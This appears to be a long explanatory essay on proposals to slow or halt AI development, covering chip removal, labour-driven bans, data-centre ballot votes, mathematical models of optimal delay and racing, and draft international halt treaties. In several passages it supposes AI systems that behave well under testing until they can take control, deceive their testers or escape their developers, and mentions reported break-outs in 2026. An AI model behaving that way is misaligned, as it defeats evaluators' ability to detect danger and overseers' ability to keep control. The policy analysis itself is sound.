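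This is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, provided governments act before dangerous models can run on ordinary computers. It is less reassuring about the state's power over business, because officials would have to confiscate equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars and inspect factories that also make chips for phones. Cremer and Kemp warn in *Democratising Risk* that governments often use emergencies to gain powers and then keep them. Their example is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to expand official secrecy and let the president alone order a launch. Compensation for owners, review by courts and a law limited to specified hardware would reduce the danger.

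Krueger acknowledged to the committee that cheaper methods might exist, but considered the cost justified. He believes human extinction is more likely than not on the present course.

### From lost jobs to a ban

Other proposals limit what AI does rather than the hardware it runs on. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to take over dangerous or monotonous work and leave teaching, care and the arts to people. They compared job satisfaction with exposure to automation in 417 occupations. According to estimates from 2013, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, which reflect the abilities of language models, this relationship weakened or reversed. Exposure means only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that satisfying jobs will disappear.

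Protecting jobs does little about a dangerous model that never leaves its laboratory. But in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that anger over lost jobs could produce a lasting ban on AI research itself. They respond to Cappelen and Hawthorne, who had suggested in a paper with Simon Goldstein that preventing small accidents might leave the public complacent, and that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

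Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never follow and may not be needed. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies can present a small accident as a technical fault they will fix, and a very large one may come too late. There may also be no useful accidents if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. The break-outs of summer 2026 partly support these doubts about the plan, since they led to investigations and calls for new rules but not to a ban.

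Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. In Sterri and Skjelbred's scenario, AI first replaces workers in many industries at once. Retraining takes time, and some workers see no point in it if AI will soon do their next job too. The workers' anger spreads to unions and small businesses, which are better placed than a small community of safety researchers to organise across borders. Eventually these groups persuade governments to sign and enforce an international ban.

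This requires the job losses to be sudden. If they come slowly, new jobs appear, governments make small concessions, and workers blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

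They concede that this is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than exploiting accidents. Most people accept that a company may replace workers with machines if it treats the workers fairly, partly because automation has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. This defence fits their plan badly, because the campaigners would want to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrived, and the workers would bear the losses without the usual compensation. Opposing a basic income would also go beyond allowing harm, since it would deliberately keep people poor to make them angry.

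The plan could also worsen the dangers it is supposed to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment might increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and raise tensions between states. People are also unlikely to trust campaigners who complain about job losses they helped to cause, so one group would have to promote automation while another organised the workers. This would probably fail if the public learned of it, and publishing the idea in a journal makes discovery more likely.

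Another objection is that dangerous models may exist long before AI has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will fund better models only if earlier ones make money, so companies must deploy AI while they are still developing it. Events in 2026 give the objection some support. By November Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, whereas evidence from early in the year had shown no fall in total employment.

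Even a successful labour movement might settle for a ban on using AI in workplaces. This would protect jobs while research on more powerful systems continued, and if politicians later lifted the ban, companies could deploy those systems all at once. A ban on research could also stop work on making AI safe, but Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would distinguish safety research from research on more powerful systems.

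### Data centres on the ballot

The largest popular movement against AI's growth so far began with local concerns. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten American states voted on 41 measures about data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters backed restrictions or bans everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected additional reviews of industrial projects.

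Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities approved outright bans, while four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Wisconsin, one community will require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

Supporters mostly cited electricity bills, water use and pollution. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Black environmental groups also objected that companies often build data centres in their neighbourhoods without giving residents a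 say. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI among the concerns, but none of these accounts mentions catastrophic risk.

The votes are therefore poor evidence that Americans want to shrink AI because they fear a catastrophe. A company that generated its own clean power and recycled its water could satisfy many objectors and still train a more dangerous model than before. It could also build in another town, and existing data centres can keep running.

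A limit of 25 megawatts would not rule out training a frontier model either. If each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre of that size can run 20,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Many such votes could still slow AI by making large sites scarce and expensive. They also show that people can organise against AI's physical infrastructure even when they have little influence over its developers.

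### What people would give up

The three forms of decrease would have very different costs. If incomes would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, holding them constant for 50 years would leave people with less than half the income they could have had. O'Neill and colleagues reply that once people have met their needs, more income adds little to their wellbeing. Economists disagree about this. Hospitals and pensions also depend on tax revenue, even in rich countries. Their argument doesn't apply to poor countries, and post-growth writers generally don't claim that it does.

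Removing AI chips would leave most of the economy alone, but it is a blunt measure. It would make systems like AlphaFold slower and more expensive to develop, whereas a ban on training powerful general models could spare them. Suppose, as before, that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Fifty years without it would then lead to 50 million deaths. To save as many lives among the eight billion people alive today, removing the chips would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Krueger considers that a tiny reduction, but for someone who puts the risk from AI at 1%, it is more than half of the total risk.

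People would also lose some protection from other dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that if humanity gave up all further technological progress, natural disasters would be guaranteed to destroy it eventually. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp answer that existing technology and redirected resources might protect people well enough. They cite a best guess that natural hazards carry at most a 0.05% risk of extinction each century. At that rate, humanity would survive for about 200,000 years on average, so new technology to protect against these hazards is not urgent.

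Dangers that people create are more urgent. Attackers could keep models they had already downloaded, while hospitals and software companies lost access to newer ones that might have helped defend them. Removing chips worldwide would weaken both sides, but criminals are the least likely to hand theirs in. Degrowth could also make defence harder, because lower revenue would leave governments with less to spend on vaccines and secure infrastructure unless they cut other spending.

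### Who would have to take part

All three forms depend on what other countries do. If two countries start with equal economies and one stops growing while the other grows by 4% a year, the second country's economy is twice as large after 18 years, and it can afford a much larger army. Similarly, Krueger says in his interview with Mattila that whoever refuses to use AI becomes weaker than those who adopt it, and easier to exploit. A country that limited automation while others did not would run this risk.

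Removing chips is more likely to succeed, because a few countries control the most important parts of the supply chain and together could stop most production. But China is developing its own chip industry, and a ban that left it out would give it a strong reason to do so faster. Krueger therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits that each can verify. They would have to agree soon, because, as *Stop AI now* points out, stopping gets harder as companies grow richer and build more data centres.

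## From 2013 to 2026: models of the best speed for a dangerous technology

Countries that pause AI, halt it or remove the chips it depends on have to decide how long to hold back. Philosophers and economists have modelled this choice mathematically. Their models can't give a reliable date because nobody has measured the risks involved, but they help explain why careful people reach opposite conclusions.

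### When does waiting stop paying?

The simplest models combine two kinds of danger that Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence*. State risk, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, builds up as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. During a delay, researchers can reduce the step risk, but state risk keeps building up.

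Here is an example with invented numbers. A superintelligence launched today has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year. Other dangers, which a safe superintelligence would end, carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. After t years of waiting, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

0.995^t × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t)

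| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Risk from other dangers during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| 14 | 4.6% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 14.0% | 14.7% |

The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of AI risk and adds half a point of other risk. By the fifteenth year, so little AI risk is left that the two changes roughly cancel, so waiting longer than 14 years no longer reduces total risk.

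*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the general rule that people should launch AGI when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent became a rational gamble for humanity in the model, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

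In a similar comparison, McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those estimates, delay is worthwhile as long as other dangers add less than about 1% a year. Natural disasters add far less than that, so only dangers that people create could justify hurrying.

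### When ordinary deaths count

The best delay is much shorter if the aim is to keep people now alive from dying of any cause, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. People have an average of 40 years left to live, so their chance of dying each year is about 2.5%, which replaces the 0.5% above. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | AI risk now 5% | AI risk now 20% | AI risk now 50% | AI risk now 80% |
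|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The starting risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10% are the same as in the first example, but the best delay is now eight months instead of 14 years. Slow progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because a short wait is enough.

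Bostrom's advice to develop AGI quickly and then pause comes from a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress changes. He assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then between 2% and 10%. A pause of up to about 16 months captures most of the benefit. If the finished system could deceive its testers or escape, this rapid progress might never come, and hurrying to build the system would be a mistake.

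### A race with one winner

So far, a single decision-maker has chosen the launch date. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. The model has four quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
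- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

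Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

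as long as μ is smaller than e × n. If it is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with the same μ, to add the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everything.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
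|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the danger here. But additional teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

Information raises the danger because a team that knows its position also knows when it must take risks. If everyone can see that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and there is full enmity between the teams, the leader will choose a safety level of only 0.2. Taking more precautions would give the second team a reason to abandon its own precautions and overtake.

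This result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to be more open, but it depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. So a team in the model cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival cheats.

### Rivals who can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, and each firm can hold back because it expects the other to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

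Firms may race at risk levels the public would find appalling, because they count only their own lost profits. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once the firms pass the safe level, the safe pace is more profitable only if racing carries a disaster risk above 10% a year.

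Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps, whereas in the 2013 model it was dangerous. Competitors in that model could only respond to information about their rivals by hurrying, but here they can use it to enforce an agreement.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence that falling behind pushes people towards unsafe development. In this 2026 experiment, participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race.

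In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's assumptions that AI would take 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period, and treats this as the pace of three competing laboratories. In the model, if a common rule limited the share of computing power that each laboratory could spend on making AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

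In Gan's model, the laboratories go too fast because each bears only part of the harm it might cause and wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Removing the contest for the prize, before correcting the other problem, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. But this figure is less reliable than it looks, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the laboratories choose the speed he has assumed. The model therefore attributes to the contest any speed that its other factors can't explain, even if the laboratories go fast because they believe the risk is low.

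The comparisons between policies are more informative. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late and keep some work private, and hostile governments could read what they did publish.

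### How much growth is worth the risk?

Even a society with no rivals would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for prosperity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year and carries an extinction risk δ each year. Society chooses the number of years T for which it will use AI, to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of survival, and the second is the wellbeing, u, that people get from consumption, which starts at c₀. The best policy is to use AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption.

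In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones supposes that AI produces growth of 10% a year. If it also carries a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and society should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from six times consumption to ten. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so society should stop at once.

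With the 1% risk, how long the technology is used depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, it approaches an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
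|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Many economists consider values of 2 or more realistic. At these values, people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth and have a great deal to lose.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble. If γ is 2 and AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if faster growth comes with medicine that halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. As in Bostrom's model, claims about what AI will do for medicine therefore deserve more scrutiny than claims about how rich it will make people.

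Jones leaves out safety research and acknowledges that delaying AI until the risk falls might be better than using it now. His calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

### Getting through the danger sooner

In Jones's model, a society that stops is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption. If existing technology carries even a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and nothing ever changes, humanity has an even chance of lasting 700 years and is certain to go extinct eventually.

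Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate total risk by multiplying the yearly danger at each level of technology by the time spent there. Moving twice as fast therefore halves the total risk, even if the next level is more dangerous, because civilisation has to pass through that level either way. But speed makes no difference if the danger never falls enough for long-term survival to be possible.

They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose the danger grows with technology but shrinks as safety policy improves, and policy improves only with time. If technology grows slowly, the accumulated danger stays finite, and in one such case humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows fast enough to outpace policy, the danger accumulates without limit and the chance is zero. This example may fit AI better than their more hopeful results, which depend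 on good policy, because legislation takes years and models change in months.

Step risk also affects the best speed if rushing makes each discovery more dangerous. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, the total step risk is the same at any speed. As an invented example, suppose a stage of development takes ten years at normal speed, state risk adds one percentage point a year, and step risk is 5 points at normal speed and rises in proportion to speed. The total risk is then 15 points at normal speed, 22.5 at half speed and 18.3 at triple speed. The lowest total, 14.1 points, comes at 1.4 times normal speed. If step risk were 20 points at normal speed instead of 5, the best speed would be about 0.7 times normal.

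In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Existing dangers such as nuclear weapons give people a reason to continue growth. But if the main danger comes from training a more capable model, the second set of numbers is a better guide, and it supports slowing down.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

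The models so far assume that people know how dangerous the technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied what happens when they don't. As Jones summarises the result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible.

For example, suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case it would bring benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years. Otherwise, adopting it causes permanent damage of 300. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = 100 on average. If people will know the truth in a year, they can wait and adopt the technology only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 190 = 152. But if they could reverse a mistake after a year, with damage of only 15, adopting now would be worth 157, which is more than waiting.

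This reasoning assumes that the truth about the technology will emerge even if nobody uses it. In 2025, the economist Joshua Gans published a model in which people learn by using the technology. If they can learn only that way, they learn nothing from a year's delay and lose a year of benefits. In the example, the delay would reduce the value of adoption from 100 to 92. Starting with small-scale use would be better than either immediate or delayed full adoption, provided the damage also stays small.

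*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides how fast to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't undo what it has built. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how much the company can add in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

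Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how selfish it is. If the company has private evidence of danger, it can go more slowly than the limit, which never leaves society worse off on average. Of the rules that give the same guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon. However, the proof doesn't cover whether regulators can observe the scale of AI accurately, and it doesn't include a foreign competitor.

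### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Competition matters because a government may promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to leave no rival time to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises.

In the scenario, again based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all of a laboratory's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus 12 months of delay. It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

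Gan then describes a policy that can keep both promises if productivity is about a fifth above this minimum. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only one eighth of it for development instead of one half, and can use much of the rest for safety. The growing stock of chips, usually cited in this debate as a cause of overhang, here allows more safety research, as long as someone stops the laboratory from using the extra chips to catch up.

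If safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss begins with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose only 4.1% over five years. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the government would have to make its promises before finding out.

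### What reverses the answer

Small changes to the invented example at the start of this section can lengthen the best delay, shorten it or remove it altogether.

| Change to the first example | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 14 years |
| Other dangers add 0.1% a year instead of 0.5% | 29 years |
| Other dangers add 2% a year | 2 years |
| AI risk starts at 4% instead of 20% | None |
| Safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10% | None |
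| Safety research removes half of the remaining risk each year | 5 years |
| A rival will launch a system with a 50% risk in three years, unless a safer one comes first | Just under 3 years |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Better evidence could show whether a year of safety research removes 1% of the risk or 50%. The best speed also depends on whether the research can continue while AI development is slow. If the research stops, a delay only adds other risks.

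Different values can also reverse the conclusion. Counting future generations, as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste", justifies very long delays for tiny reductions in risk, while counting only people now alive often justifies no delay. Bostrom points out that, among people now alive, those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

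Governments can avoid some of this uncertainty by letting test results determine the launch date. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so the tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, good results bring the launch forward by about two years but slightly raise the risk. These benefits assume that a dangerous system doesn't recognise the tests and behave well until they are over.

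## 2025 and 2026: proposals for an international halt

One country can't delay AI development alone if developers elsewhere carry on, so an enforced international halt is meant to bind all developers. In 2025 and 2026, supporters of a halt began to work out in detail who would have to do what.

The call with the widest support came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter. Its one-sentence statement, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

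The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The signatories' politics varied widely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and several AI researchers based in China. A comment on a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI without proof that it is safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

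The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause, whereas this prohibition has no end date. It is also harder to apply, because nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so a workable ban would have to stop developers well short of superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Its two conditions also may not be met together, since voters who fear for their jobs could reject a system that scientists agree is safe.

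### Four scenarios

Five months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared a halt with three alternatives and rated four dangers under each of the four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
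|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | Companies stay in charge, and governments intervene little | High | High | Medium | Medium |
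| Threat of sabotage | Rival states threaten to disrupt each other's dangerous projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI projects worldwide. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that could last decades.

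Barnett and Scher call the other three scenarios reckless. The national project resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for racing China and depends on the same demanding conditions. The country pursuing it would also have to avoid war with the rivals it hopes to dominate. Under light-touch regulation, companies would race one another and could not protect their models from theft by foreign states. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive acceleration could make this safe, because some weapons, such as engineered germs, may be much easier to use than to defend against.

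Their ratings are judgements, not estimates of probability, and the comparison is biased towards the halt because its low ratings assume that it works. The difficulty of achieving a halt appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. Suppose a successful halt leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe, a failed attempt leads to a 60% risk because countries then race in secret, and the best alternative carries a 40% risk. Attempting a halt is then safer only if its chance of success is above about 36%. If a failed attempt did not raise the risk above 40%, any chance of success would make the attempt safer than the alternative.

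The verdict also depends on premises that Barnett and Scher list, including that advanced AI is very hard to control and that countries could agree on a long halt and enforce it. If control is fairly easy, a halt loses much of its advantage. Even by their own ratings, a halt protects people from lasting tyranny no better than light-touch regulation does. Their more modest proposal, to build the off switch without yet deciding to use it, is easier to accept because governments could also use the switch against terrorists or an escaped AI.

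### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors described a form of the sabotage scenario called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would threaten to disrupt any rival project that seemed likely to produce an overwhelming advantage or an uncontrollable system. If the threats were believable, all sides would keep their AI below the danger level without a treaty, and nobody would have to carry out the threats.

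Barnett and Scher explain why this might not be stable. Rivals need a shared understanding of what is forbidden, and they have to notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before it succeeds. Security must keep out terrorists but not rival states. These conditions are easiest to meet while training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in one place, and they would fail if a little further training could make an existing model dangerous.

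Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect precedent because it discourages the use of weapons, which everyone would notice, whereas these threats would have to discourage development. A government might act on mistaken intelligence and start a war. The threats also offer little protection if both sides rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons without recognising the danger. States could make the arrangement more stable by admitting observers or dismantling data centres, but Barnett and Scher point out that it would then resemble a negotiated off switch.

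### Finding the chips and setting the limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a halt in fifteen draft articles, though they acknowledge that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. The draft comes from Barnett and Scher's team at MIRI, so it develops their view and isn't independent support for it.

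Countries would first have 120 days to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into them, and their owners would use the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

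The draft then limits training according to the number of arithmetic operations.

| Operations | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The highest limit, 10^24 operations, is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Somebody with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. People could keep using existing models, even those trained with more than 10^24 operations. Officials could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

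Limits on compute alone would soon become too weak. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Applied research, such as drug discovery, could continue.

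They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and check where they work. But a small group could explore a new approach on ordinary computers unnoticed. The research ban is therefore likely to be the hardest part of the draft to verify, and it would also intrude most on individuals.

### Checking that everyone complies

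Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables can prevent large training runs while still letting people use older models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

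Chips that could prove how they had been used would make inspections less intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that existing methods are enough for licensing and reporting rules, but that the mechanisms needed for a treaty between rivals are still in early research. It cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and installing them widely another four. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, they would not be in wide use until mid-2032 at the earliest. Scher and colleagues hope that adapting existing chips would shorten installation to one or two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, leaves open whether people could use ordinary consumer chips to break the limits.

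Armed forces would probably resist inspections most strongly. Under the draft, inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive facilities, even though a rival would most suspect cheating there. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a country's security.

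*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But AI chips, unlike nuclear missiles, have everyday civilian uses, and the same chips that run a chatbot can train a forbidden model.

A halt would also have to be more reliable than nuclear treaties have been. People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan and Israel obtained them without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, which would make even one failure too many.

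### Who would enforce a halt?

The United States and China would form an executive council and could invite other countries to join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without binding other countries, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Other countries that signed the agreement could use monitored chips but would not have a vote at first, and those that refused to sign would face export controls.

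Each council member would have a veto, which makes the draft more acceptable to both powers but weakens enforcement. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it was in breach. Both could still use satellites and spies to look for violations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. Refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion but wouldn't prove a violation.

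A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. After that, it might face sanctions or have to give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack the facilities involved, even in a country that had never signed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The halt therefore relies on the same kind of threat as the sabotage scenario, although inspections and a chance to explain should make mistaken attacks less likely. A country could withdraw with a year's notice if it first gave up its AI chips, but it might leave and keep them, and sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

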